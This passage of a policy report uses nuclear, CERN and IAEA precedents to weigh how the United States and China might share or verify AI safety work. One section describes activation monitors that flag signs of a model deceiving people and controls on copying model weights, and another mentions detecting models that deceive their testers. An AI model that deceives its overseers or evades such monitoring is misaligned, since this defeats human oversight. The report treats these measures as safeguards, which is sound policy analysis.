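The United States and China continued their civilian work. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and they later opened a training centre for nuclear security near Beijing. But theft also continued. Pan reports that, according to the US Justice Department, Chinese hackers broke into the reactor company Westinghouse while it was negotiating a lawful transfer of technology to China. In 2018 the United States heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China, citing theft and possible military use.

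Stanford University re-established contact with the weapons academy and held six workshops in Beijing between 2014 and 2019, mostly on nuclear terrorism and later on North Korea. Its main partner was the academy's strategic studies centre. Brandt and Hecker explain that the organisers avoided the design of security equipment, partly because American authorities worried about losing intellectual property. The organisers reasoned that China could build whatever it needed, so it was more useful to discuss what threats to expect and what a security system should be able to do.

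In one exercise, young specialists from both countries invented ways for terrorists to steal radioactive material and attack a city in a made-up region. At a later workshop they compared sets of radiation detectors that might stop such attacks. Nobody had to describe a real port or weak point. The pandemic halted the programme in early 2020.

The organisers admit that success is hard to measure, and they judge it partly by attendance and praise from Chinese colleagues. Hecker cites Brad Roberts's broader review of semi-official nuclear dialogues, which found that the talks had helped each side understand the other but had not changed policy for long or reduced mistrust much. Discussing only imaginary cities may be one of the limits participants have to accept to protect secrets.

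Strategic competition has derailed official contact on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, but smaller, unofficial talks continue. On 28 and 29 July 2026, NTI held a dialogue with two Chinese organisations at the training centre near Beijing. The experts discussed new reactor types, attacks on nuclear plants, and the use of AI to detect intruders and manage data at nuclear sites. Thorpe, writing for NTI, says such talks have taken place several times since 2018 and the participants still find plenty to agree on.

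### Where AI safety methods might fall on Ding's scale

Ding's cases are all nuclear, so placing AI methods on his scale is an inference.

Two-person approval for copying model weights would probably be among the simpler safeguards to share. The developer sets up its computers so that no employee can copy the weights without a second person's consent. Like a PAL, this guards against someone who already has physical access. An American could explain it to a Chinese engineer in a few minutes without describing any American system. The Chinese company would then build its own version or decide, as the Soviets did, to have employees watch one another instead.

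Activation monitoring looks much more complex. A small program reads the numbers inside a model as the model runs, and raises an alarm when they resemble patterns seen when the model was deceiving someone. The idea is public, but making a monitor reliable takes experience with false alarms and with how training changes a model. Researchers helping a rival install one might need to look inside the rival's model and study examples of its worst behaviour. By Ding's reasoning, the two teams would first need to get to know each other by working on something less sensitive. They could practise on a model whose weights are already public, much as the American and Russian laboratories did basic physics together while building trust.

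Ding's scale measures how hard a technology is to hand over, but not how much it would strengthen the recipient. Strengthening a rival was hardly a concern with nuclear locks, because a PAL doesn't make a bomb more powerful. It is a concern with AI. RLHF, for example, is easy to describe and also makes models much more capable, so sharing a method like it could reduce the leader's advantage.

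## How did CERN bring rival states' scientists together?

The particle physics laboratory CERN mostly avoided the problem weapons laboratories had in deciding which secrets to share with rivals, because it chose work that involved few secrets. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, CERN is limited to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". It must also ensure that its results are "published or otherwise made generally available", so a visitor who took every result home would have had it only a little earlier than everyone else.

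### Why CERN built accelerators but no reactors

In 1950 it wasn't obvious that particle physics could be separated from weapons work. People still thought of physics as including bombs, power reactors and state secrets, according to the historian John Krige (Physics Today, 2004). That June Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate, proposed that European governments fund a shared laboratory. His model was Brookhaven, which nine American universities funded together. Brookhaven was about to have both a nuclear reactor and a large accelerator, a machine that speeds up particles so that physicists can study their collisions. Many Europeans hoped to get both.

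Rabi wanted an accelerator but no reactor. Governments associated reactors with atomic power, and he expected each to put its own nuclear programme and its dealings with Washington ahead of a shared reactor. An accelerator would help European physics recover without directly making any member richer or better armed. By choosing an accelerator, the founders separated open work from secret work before anyone had to decide which documents a visitor could read.

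The separation was less complete for people than for results. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* describes how, in 1956, the American physicist Frederick Seitz urged the Defense Department to fund high-energy physics. Seitz valued the field partly for its "uniquely trained manpower", since nuclear physicists had helped develop many of the weapons of the Second World War.

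### Two laboratories instead of one

CERN's twelve founding members were European states, some of which had recently fought each other. The Soviet Union was never a member. Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto report in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* that Soviet delegates informally proposed joining in 1955. CERN had decided to admit no new members for at least two years and turned them down.

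Boris Vannikov, a senior official in the ministry that ran the Soviet nuclear programme, advised against joining CERN. He believed the United States had arranged its creation and would make extensive use of its results. He also warned that communist countries could pay for the equipment and still lose access to it in the event of "possible complications".

The Soviet Union and ten other socialist countries founded their own laboratory in 1956, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow. It took over formerly secret military facilities. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) reports that JINR, like CERN, promised to work for peaceful purposes. The two blocs then exchanged scientists while each kept sole control of its own laboratories.

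The first exchanges were small, but they grew after 1967, when the Soviet Union completed the world's most powerful accelerator near Serpukhov, south of Moscow. It reached more than twice the energy of CERN's best machine. On 4 July that year, CERN signed an agreement covering equipment, visits, shared data and joint teams at Serpukhov.

| Route | Start | Who went | Work or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
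| Dubna to CERN | 1960 | Three physicists, for six months | Theory and work at CERN's accelerators |
| CERN to Dubna | 1961 | Two researchers, for six months | Accelerator design and particle detectors |
| France to Serpukhov | 1966 agreement | More than 100 researchers, with families | Mirabelle, a large French-built detector |
| CERN to Serpukhov | 1967 agreement | Joint teams | Equipment to extract the beam and separate its particles |
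| United States to Serpukhov | 1970 agreement | Seven scientists | American equipment |
| Soviet Union to Fermilab, near Chicago | 1970 agreement | Seven scientists and their families, for a year | Soviet equipment |

In January 1968 the Soviet government also opened Serpukhov to scientists from all of Dubna's member states, according to JINR. The Americans came late because both superpowers insisted on strict reciprocity, including exchanges of equivalent specialists and a balanced flow of information, and because many American laboratories contained classified areas. Fermilab could host Soviet visitors more easily because its work was unclassified.

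The terms also depended on which side had the better accelerator. In 1967, CERN made economic concessions to get access to the Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov. By 1975, the Soviets wanted to use the larger accelerator that CERN was building, and CERN asked them to contribute money and equipment.

### Getting equipment past export controls

CERN promised to publish its results, but Western governments still worried about the equipment. They restricted exports to the communist bloc through a committee called CoCom, partly to keep Soviet engineers from learning to make Western products by taking them apart.

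Before shipping anything to Serpukhov, CERN sorted the equipment by where it came from and whether it had arrived in Switzerland under restrictions. It then asked the governments concerned for permission to send 22 commercially made components. The European governments agreed, but the United States blocked a laser and some similar equipment. The Serpukhov staff had to find substitutes. Switzerland simplified the process by letting CERN declare for itself what it was sending.

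Computers caused more trouble. *Investigating CERN's Science Diplomacy in the Midst of the Cold War* describes serious friction between Washington and London, involving the CIA, over machines from the British manufacturer ICL. A computer that analyses particle tracks can also do calculations for weapons design, even if the physicists have promised not to use it that way.

Soviet specialists also gained tacit knowledge from CERN, with everyone's approval. They helped build and test its particle separator so that they could learn to use it. In 1970 Bernard Gregory, who ran CERN, argued that they had to be in Geneva to understand the apparatus. CERN could safely teach them because the skill was of little use outside particle physics. An AI company that taught a rival's engineers to train a large model would be giving away the skill its business depends on.

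### What the United States got out of openness

Krige argues that scientific openness and intelligence gathering were "two sides of the same coin". In 1950 a State Department panel that included Rabi published a report in favour of international scientific exchange. A classified appendix recommended that American scientists discuss science freely and openly at conferences and with personal contacts, to find out what other countries were doing without raising suspicion. Krige thinks CERN was a useful base for this kind of informal intelligence gathering, though he describes no covert operation there.

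The first big test came in August 1955, at a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Soviet delegation of 78 included KGB staff. The Americans, many of whom had thought little of Soviet science, were surprised by how good it was. They also heard that the Soviet Union had nearly finished a huge accelerator. Seitz made his appeal to the Defense Department after learning of the accelerator, and a congressman who oversaw atomic research concluded that America was training too few scientists. The conference built friendships but also gave Americans new reasons to compete. A Chinese laboratory that impressed American visitors with its AI safety work might have the same effect.

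Openness could also serve as inspection. From 1947 the United States supplied foreign researchers with radioactive isotopes for medicine and research. Recipients had to report on their work every six months and admit qualified scientists of any nationality, who could see whether anyone was misusing the material. The programme is weak evidence about rivals, because the United States excluded the Soviet Union.

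American officials also thought their country would gain the most from published science. It had already used foreign discoveries to develop radar and the atomic bomb. Most of the commissioners in charge of atomic energy expected the United States to benefit from published findings "more quickly and more fully than any other nation" because its technology was better. An AI leader could make the same argument for publishing only if it could turn new ideas into working systems faster than its rivals, and relying on that advantage would be risky if its lead were short.

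### Opening fusion research

Particle physics at CERN was open from the start, but governments kept fusion research secret for years before opening it. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, as in a hydrogen bomb. In the early 1950s Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each secretly studied whether they could control the process to generate electricity. An American physicist recalled in Inference that even attending a seminar on the subject at Los Alamos required a security clearance.

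The Soviet Union made the first move in April 1956, when Igor Kurchatov, who led its nuclear programme, visited Britain with the Soviet leaders and lectured to about 300 physicists at the Harwell laboratory. He told them that his country had worked on controlled fusion for six years and showed them equations, diagrams and photographs. According to ITER's *60 years ago*, Western scientists were eager to respond, but many officials, especially in Washington, suspected a trick to make naive physicists give away secrets. The audience learned nothing major from the lecture, since the Soviets had been following much the same path as the British and Americans.

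The West took another two years to follow. On 30 August 1958, just before a second United Nations conference in Geneva, the United States and Britain announced that they were declassifying their programmes. The US Department of Energy says that foreign scientists' remarks encouraged the change, as did a recognition that the research would not produce a weapon any time soon.

Hof (2025) points out in *Fusion divided* that the governments declassified only magnetic confinement fusion, which holds the hot fuel in place with magnetic fields. Inertial confinement, which uses lasers or particle beams, remained secret because its physics was too close to that of hydrogen bombs.

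At Geneva the scientists found that they had duplicated much of one another's work and that none of them was near a working reactor. ZETA, a British machine that had raised great hopes, held its fuel far less well than its builders had thought. A physicist at Los Alamos remembered that "the Russians had more to teach us than we them". Secrecy had protected little that rivals didn't already have, and it had kept each country from learning that the others were stuck too.

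After military secrecy eased, the hope of future profit was still enough to keep even friendly countries from building a joint fusion laboratory. CERN set up a study group on fusion in 1958, but one of its advisers, Patrick Blackett, warned of patent problems. The following year, its leading board suggested that CERN stay out of a field with commercial and strategic significance. Britain, which had a lead to protect and a new nuclear agreement with the United States, opposed closer collaboration. The study group had held ten meetings by 1964 and helped laboratories keep track of one another's plans.

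Fusion's openness did have a later benefit. In Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, the American physicist Frank von Hippel, who worked with Soviet scientists on arms control, calls fusion the most open area of physics internationally. He doubts it was an accident that fusion physicists filled the top two posts in the Soviet group he dealt with.

### CERN's break with Russia

The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 raised doubts about continuing the exchanges, but they survived. The invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended most of them. Ukraine was an associate member of CERN, which may help explain the stronger response.

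CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. In 2023 its experimental teams stopped naming Russian institutes in the author lists of their papers, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). That December CERN's governing council decided to let its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire. CERN (2023) announced that relations with Belarusian institutions would end on 27 June 2024 and with Russian ones on 30 November 2024.

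CERN's decision to cut ties with Russian institutes affected fewer than 500 scientists in a worldwide community of about 17,000. Russians who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay. A CERN spokesman quoted in Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* estimated that around 90 scientists had moved to other laboratories and could carry on.

CERN also kept its agreement with Dubna, which is an international organisation even though it is in Russia. The relationship is much reduced. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that the two had already barred each other's scientists from their councils and committees, cancelled joint conferences and lost their observer status with each other. In mid-2026 CERN was still telling Dubna's staff that their institute's participation continued under the restrictions of March 2022 (CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated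 to JINR*). Critics object to the exception, and To Vima's opinion piece *Science Under Siege* argues that such openness can let in espionage and military exploitation.

Russia has kept a larger role in ITER, the international fusion project in southern France. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported in September that Russia was still involved despite European Union sanctions. Political strain therefore doesn't affect every open project equally, even when the same governments are involved.

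CERN gave the war as its reason for the break and did not accuse Russia of stealing anything. Open science had removed a major cause of suspicion, but it couldn't protect the partnership from a political decision. Vannikov's fear of paying for equipment and then losing access came true almost 70 years later, for Russian institutes that had helped build CERN's detectors. They can still read CERN's published results, but they lost the chance to take part in the experiments and learn from the people running them. If two AI rivals stopped cooperating, each could likewise keep using the safety methods they had published together, but any work that relied on access to the other's staff or computers would stop.

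### Which of CERN's conditions AI meets

Frontier AI lacks the conditions that let CERN do without secrets, although AI research resembles particle physics in some ways. Its largest machines cost more than most countries can afford, which is why people propose a "CERN for AI", and its researchers are used to publishing.

AI research has much greater commercial value than particle physics. CERN's leaders hesitated over fusion even when a reactor was still a distant hope, and AI companies already sell their models to the public. A cheaper way to train a model could help one company take customers from another, whereas a particle discovery didn't threaten any member's industry.

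Frontier AI also has immediate military uses. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and choosing a different machine would not separate these uses as neatly as Rabi separated accelerators from reactors. A joint project could promise not to do military work, but a partner's armed forces could still use what it produced.

AI results are also easier to copy than CERN's were. Scientists who read about a CERN discovery still needed an accelerator to do similar work, and Serpukhov's staff needed training even after the equipment arrived. Anyone with suitable chips can use copied model weights immediately.

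Verification research on ordinary chips comes much closer to CERN's conditions, and the two governments could publish it from the start.

For other safety research, fusion is the better guide, because governments opened one branch of fusion research and kept another secret. For example, the United States and China could publish their methods for detecting whether a model is deceiving its testers while keeping weapons tests and training methods secret. Publishing would be easiest for problems that neither side has solved. American and Chinese laboratories may be trying the same failed methods without knowing it, as the fusion laboratories did before 1958. Persuading a company to publish a working method that improves its product would be much harder.

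## How does the IAEA inspect nuclear plants without taking their secrets?

The IAEA can't avoid secrets the way CERN did, because it inspects working nuclear plants, some of which belong to competing companies. It has to satisfy other governments that nobody there is making material for a bomb. The IAEA calls its accounting, monitoring and inspections "safeguards". In 2024 it applied them in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

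Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The standard terms are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. They oblige the IAEA to "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. They also limit inspectors to checking whether anyone has diverted the material to nuclear explosives. That limit probably protects more secrets than the obligation does, because inspectors can check this mostly by counting the material.

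### Counting the material

The method resembles stocktaking in a shop. The IAEA divides each plant into areas, and the operator records all the nuclear material that enters or leaves each one. Inspectors compare the records with a physical count:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + material received − material sent out) − closing stock.

Suppose an area starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and sends out 480 kg. It should then hold 1,020 kg. If the count is 1,018 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for, and inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the gap. The IAEA's formal conclusion for each area is the amount unaccounted for, with its margin of error, and this figure contains no information about how the plant works.

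A state can ask the IAEA to draw a separate area around a commercially sensitive step. If a company has a secret way of making fuel pellets, for instance, inspectors can measure the uranium going in and the pellets and scrap coming out without watching the machines in between.

On routine inspections, inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" and look at the plant's records. The IAEA picks these points after studying the plant's design, and together they must provide the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum design information it needs, and a state can refuse to send its most sensitive drawings to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), such drawings normally stay under an IAEA seal at the plant, where inspectors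 can consult them again.

### Limits on the inspectors

INFCIRC/153 also limits the time inspectors can spend at a plant. The limit depends partly on enrichment, the share of uranium-235, which is the kind of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. At plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the yearly maximum is

30 × √E inspector-days, or 450 if that is more.

E is the plant's stock or its annual throughput, whichever is larger, measured in "effective kilograms". Plutonium counts at its full weight, so a plant with 400 kg of plutonium would have at most 600 inspector-days a year. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A kilogram enriched to 90%, which is suitable for a bomb, counts as 0.81 effective kilograms, while a kilogram of reactor fuel at 4% counts as 0.0016, about 500 times less. Inspectors therefore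 get the most time at plants with the most dangerous material, and have less time to look around other plants.

The IAEA usually gives a week's notice of a routine inspection, or 24 hours if the plant holds plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. It can also make some routine inspections at random without notice. The host's staff may accompany the inspectors as long as this doesn't delay the inspectors, who may not operate the plant's equipment.

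A host state can refuse particular inspectors. The IAEA sends it each candidate's name, nationality, qualifications and grade, and the state has 30 days to reply. It can also object after an inspector has started work, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. INFCIRC/153 doesn't require the state to give a reason, so a government can exclude an inspector it suspects of spying without having to prove it, but it can also exclude one for being good at the job. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the head of the IAEA can take the matter to its 35-country Board of Governors.

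### The gas-centrifuge plant

Enrichment plants are the hardest commercial case. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms move outward, which leaves the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many into a cascade. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how operators connect them and how often the uranium passes through.

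Enriching enough natural uranium for a bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the measure of enrichment effort. A commercial plant with a capacity of a million units a year could in principle do this in under two days, once someone had rearranged the cascades.

Inspectors therefore have good reason to want to see the cascade hall. But centrifuge designs are valuable commercial secrets, and they would also help another country build its own enrichment plant. Even on a short visit, an inspector could count the machines and divide the plant's capacity by that number to work out the capacity of each one. The IAEA also had an interest in limiting what its inspectors learned, since they come from many countries.

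Measuring only what enters and leaves the hall would protect the designs, but it would miss one way of cheating. An operator could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it and take it out by a route inspectors weren't watching, and the accounts for the declared uranium would still balance.

*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) describes how disagreements about access delayed a standard approach to inspections for more than a decade. The United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia began the project in November 1980 with the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency. Even close partners found it hard to agree. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran a joint enrichment business and tried to negotiate as one, but by late 1981 the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the IAEA for the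 plant at Almelo.

According to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade areas after two and a half years. At a plant with a capacity of up to a million separative work units a year, inspectors could enter the cascade hall 4 to 12 times a year. The operator had to let them in within two hours of a request, which was enough time to cover sensitive equipment and put documents away, but not to rebuild the pipework and hide the evidence.

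Inside the cascade hall, the inspectors follow an agreed route. They look for changes to the pipes that would let a cascade make highly enriched uranium. They can also measure gamma rays from the gas in the pipes, for which they only need to know whether the gas is highly enriched. The centrifuges' casings hide their moving parts. Other inspections continue outside the hall, where staff weigh and connect the uranium cylinders.

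A rough calculation shows how much protection the visits give. If misuse leaves visible traces for d days and inspectors make n visits at random times in a year, then

chance of at least one visit in time = 1 − (1 − d/365)ⁿ.

| Days the evidence stays visible | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29% | 64% |
| 60 | 51% | 88% |

The day counts are invented, and inspections outside the hall would improve the odds of detection. Still, 12 visits would seriously deter a government that feared exposure, while 4 might not stop one that needed only a month.

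According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the project concluded in February 1983 that the approach should apply equally to every country with the technology. Equal treatment meant that no company had to show inspectors more than its competitors did. The bargaining continued after that, and an IAEA negotiator recalls in *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from the American government laboratory PNNL, that he was still working on the arrangements in 1985. Walker thinks the compromise was worth the trouble. But the six countries were all on friendly terms, so their success is better evidence about commercial rivals than about military ones.

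### What Iraq hid

Careful inspection of a declared plant doesn't reveal a secret one. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the declared nuclear material at its Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor there in 1981, people asked whether safeguards would have detected misuse of the reactor in time, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997).

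After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq's main effort had been a large undeclared nuclear weapons programme. It included electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method that the United States had used in the Second World War and later declassified. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings near those that IAEA inspectors had been visiting. The IAEA inspectors had no right to enter the nearby buildings on a routine inspection, because their access was limited to the strategic points.

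The rules that protected secrets were only partly to blame for the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's hidden programme. INFCIRC/153 allowed "special inspections" beyond the agreed places if the IAEA considered its information inadequate, but the IAEA had never used this power to search for a hidden programme. It needed a reason to ask, and then either Iraq's consent or a decision by its board. Inspectors who saw only the agreed places were unlikely to find such a reason.

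The discovery led to several years of reform. In 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. According to an IAEA booklet, the protocol aims to provide assurance about "possible undeclared activities" as well as declared ones. It requires a state to describe every building on its nuclear sites and to report related research, the manufacture and export of certain equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years (text reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

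Inspectors can ask to see any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles, which may reveal undeclared nuclear work. But the protocol does not let the IAEA "mechanistically or systematically" check everything the state has declared. Away from declared sites, a state that can't provide access may offer a neighbouring location or another way to answer the inspectors' question.

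### Managed access

The protocol opened many more places to inspectors, so governments wanted new protection for any secrets inside them. They agreed on managed access, which limits inspections to protect secrets but still lets inspectors answer their question. For example, a host might cover equipment, or take inspectors on a route that shows what a building is for but avoids a sensitive room.

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) shows that the governments argued mainly about which reasons a host could give for limiting inspectors' access. Germany wanted to include protecting centrifuge technology, because its spread would help others make weapons. It also proposed covering "classified" information in general. The Netherlands objected that a state could then classify anything it wanted to hide. Australia at first suggested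 national security as a reason, but later thought the term too open to interpretation.

The final text allows managed access for three purposes: to prevent the release of information that could help spread nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect commercially sensitive information. It does not list "national security" or "classified information" as grounds for managed access.

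The state decides which of its information is commercially sensitive and how to protect it, but its restrictions must not stop the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Greece wanted the text to specify that the IAEA would judge what was necessary. The chairman thought this was already understood and left the wording alone. The host therefore can't insist that an inspection was good enough.

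Suppose inspectors want to know whether a workshop is making undeclared centrifuges. The owner could cover the machine tools and take product drawings off the walls. If the covers also hid every finished part, the inspectors could reject the arrangement and ask to examine some of the parts or take wipe samples. The owner would then have to find another way to satisfy them.

The protocol encourages states to identify in advance the places where they may want managed access. The IAEA reported that this worked easily in field trials and avoided surprises. In the same trials, inspectors already on a site reached the place they asked to see within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. But those sites belonged to governments that had volunteered, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly a government with something to hide would grant access.

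Several countries also worried about unfamiliar instruments. Algeria, Argentina and others wanted a veto over new inspection methods, while the United States wanted the IAEA to be free to use any technically feasible method. Under the compromise, the IAEA generally has to consult the state and get the board's agreement to use a new method, but the state can't veto it. At places the state hasn't declared, however, the IAEA needs the state's consent for methods other than wipe samples, visual checks and radiation measurements.

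### From the plant to Vienna

Inspectors still learn a good deal, so the IAEA also has to control what happens to the information afterwards. For example, when a cylinder of uranium arrives, the plant operator measures its weight and enrichment and records the figures. The national authority passes them on to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of that month. Inspectors later compare the report with the plant's records, and they may weigh the cylinder and measure its enrichment themselves. Cameras and instruments at the plant can also send data automatically to the IAEA in Vienna. The state has to protect these communications, and the IAEA has to take account of commercial secrets when it sends them.

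In Vienna, the IAEA classifies the information and controls who can read it. Under INFCIRC/153, staff may see specific information only if their safeguards duties require it. The IAEA offers briefings on its classification system to member states but not to the public.

The IAEA sends the national authority a statement of the results, usually within 60 days of the inspection. It doesn't report directly to the plant operator, though the authority may pass the results on.

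| Who | What they normally learn about the cylinder |
|---|---|
| Plant operator | Everything |
| National authority | The operator's figures and the inspection results |
| Inspectors | The operator's figures and their own measurements |
| Other IAEA staff | Only what their safeguards duties require |
| Board of Governors | Overall conclusions, with specific details only where necessary |
| Public | At most a national total and the name and location of the plant |

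The board receives an annual report on safeguards. The report for 2007 covered 82 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. For 47 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For the other 35, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it had not finished looking for undeclared activities. These conclusions do not include plant measurements, such as the weight of a particular cylinder.

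The confidentiality rules became stricter in 1997, mainly because governments knew they would be handing over more information. An early draft of the protocol promised a "stringent regime" for confidential information. Japan complained that the draft had no way to enforce this promise, and pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on confidentiality. The final text requires rules for handling information, conditions of employment that protect it, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The board approves these rules and reviews them periodically.

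If a secret leaks, the state can ask the IAEA's board to consider the matter. Disputes can go to three arbitrators, and the state can claim for damage under international law. None of this makes the information secret again, so the system depends mostly on preventing leaks.

Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no case up to 2010 in which the IAEA had broken its duty to protect such information. Its record since then is more contested. In 2020 Reuters obtained a confidential report about Iran's plan to install three more cascades at its Natanz plant, according to Press TV's *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020). Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna has complained that the Western media always get the board's reports before its meetings. IAEA staff may not be responsible, because the board's member governments also receive the reports and any of them could pass one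 to a journalist. More seriously, Iran has claimed that leaked information helped saboteurs attack its plants, as IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026) reported in September, but it has not publicly proved this.

### States that choose what to offer

The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They don't have to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Each has made a voluntary agreement to offer certain facilities, and the IAEA decides which of them to inspect. They can also choose which measures from the Additional Protocol to accept.

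The American version explicitly protects military secrets. When the president sent it to the Senate in 2002, he attached an arrangement listing some of the measures the United States would use to protect sensitive information, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). The United States can also exclude activities of direct national security significance. But an American regulation reprinted by FindLaw requires operators to show government-authorised IAEA representatives classified information relevant to an inspection. A nuclear-weapon state can therefore tolerate some exposure when it controls where that happens and who sees the material.

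Ordinary members have a smaller exemption, which lets them withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military uses other than weapons, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. The IAEA learns the total amount and composition of the material, but nothing classified about the military activity. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use, and until then the IAEA has to rely largely on the state's promise.

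In an AI agreement, the United States and China would resemble the nuclear-weapon states more than ordinary members. Both have powerful models with military uses, neither is offering to give them up, and no other country could force them to. Each would probably want to keep inspectors out of data centres that serve its armed forces or spy agencies.

Such exemptions do less harm in the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary agreements, because nobody relies on those inspections to show that the five countries have no bombs. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of AI models, a data centre closed to inspectors would be an obvious place to break the agreement. If an "IAEA for AI" let each side choose which sites to offer, its inspections would prove little about the sites left out.

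The Hexapartite Safeguards Project is a better precedent because its members accepted the same visits on the same terms and opened the rooms they most wanted to protect. The United States and China could likewise agree on equal numbers of visits and equal notice. They would first have to agree to open military data centres to inspection. The six countries never faced that question because their project covered only commercial plants.

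## What happens when inspectors are suspected of spying?

The rules that restrict IAEA inspectors do little to reassure a host that thinks the inspectors work for its enemy. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the first plan for nuclear inspection to the United Nations. He proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work and send inspectors to look for secret work. Soviet officials objected that this would let foreigners interfere in the country's internal affairs and spy on it. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and inspectors who had toured Soviet industry could have helped it choose targets. But the Soviet Union was also secretly building a bomb, so it had a reason to refuse even if every inspector had been honest.

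In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military bases and photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told him it was an espionage scheme. The exchange would have been lopsided, because anyone could already learn a great deal about the United States from maps and newspapers. Within a year, American U-2 spy planes were photographing the Soviet Union without its permission.

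The Soviet Union objected that inspection would be used for spying and refused both plans before any inspector had entered the country. Iraq made the same complaint in the 1990s about inspectors already working there, and it was at least partly right.

### How UNSCOM came to rely on spies

The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. UNSCOM had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. UNSCOM's inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy records and take samples.

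UNSCOM began with a handful of UN officials and no budget. Governments lent it experts and usually kept paying their salaries, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the body that later replaced it. Governments also lent aircraft, computers and detection equipment, often with operators. In 1998, more than 40 of the roughly 60 staff in the New York office were still on loan. UNMOVIC concedes that it was sometimes hard to show that the loaned staff answered only to UNSCOM.

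National laboratories analysed the UNSCOM inspectors' samples, and sometimes only one laboratory did. UNSCOM gave Iraq no share of the samples and usually kept none itself, so when Iraq disputed the results, there was often nothing left to retest.

In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and described how Iraq was hiding its weapons programmes. The security forces that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam, and they used the same coded radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for evidence of hidden weapons would also hear how Iraq protected its leader.

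Scott Ritter, a former American marine who worked for UNSCOM, asked Israeli intelligence for radio scanners. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat in charge of UNSCOM, approved the plan in 1996. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq and recorded the security forces' messages (Lippman and Gellman, 1999, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*). UNSCOM couldn't decode the recordings, so it gave them to Britain, Israel and the United States. Some contained warnings that inspectors were on their way, but the translations came back too late to use that day. In September 1996 Ekeus complained to the head of the CIA that UNSCOM had carried out three of these missions and seen none of the data (Gellman, *UNSCOM colluded with US*).

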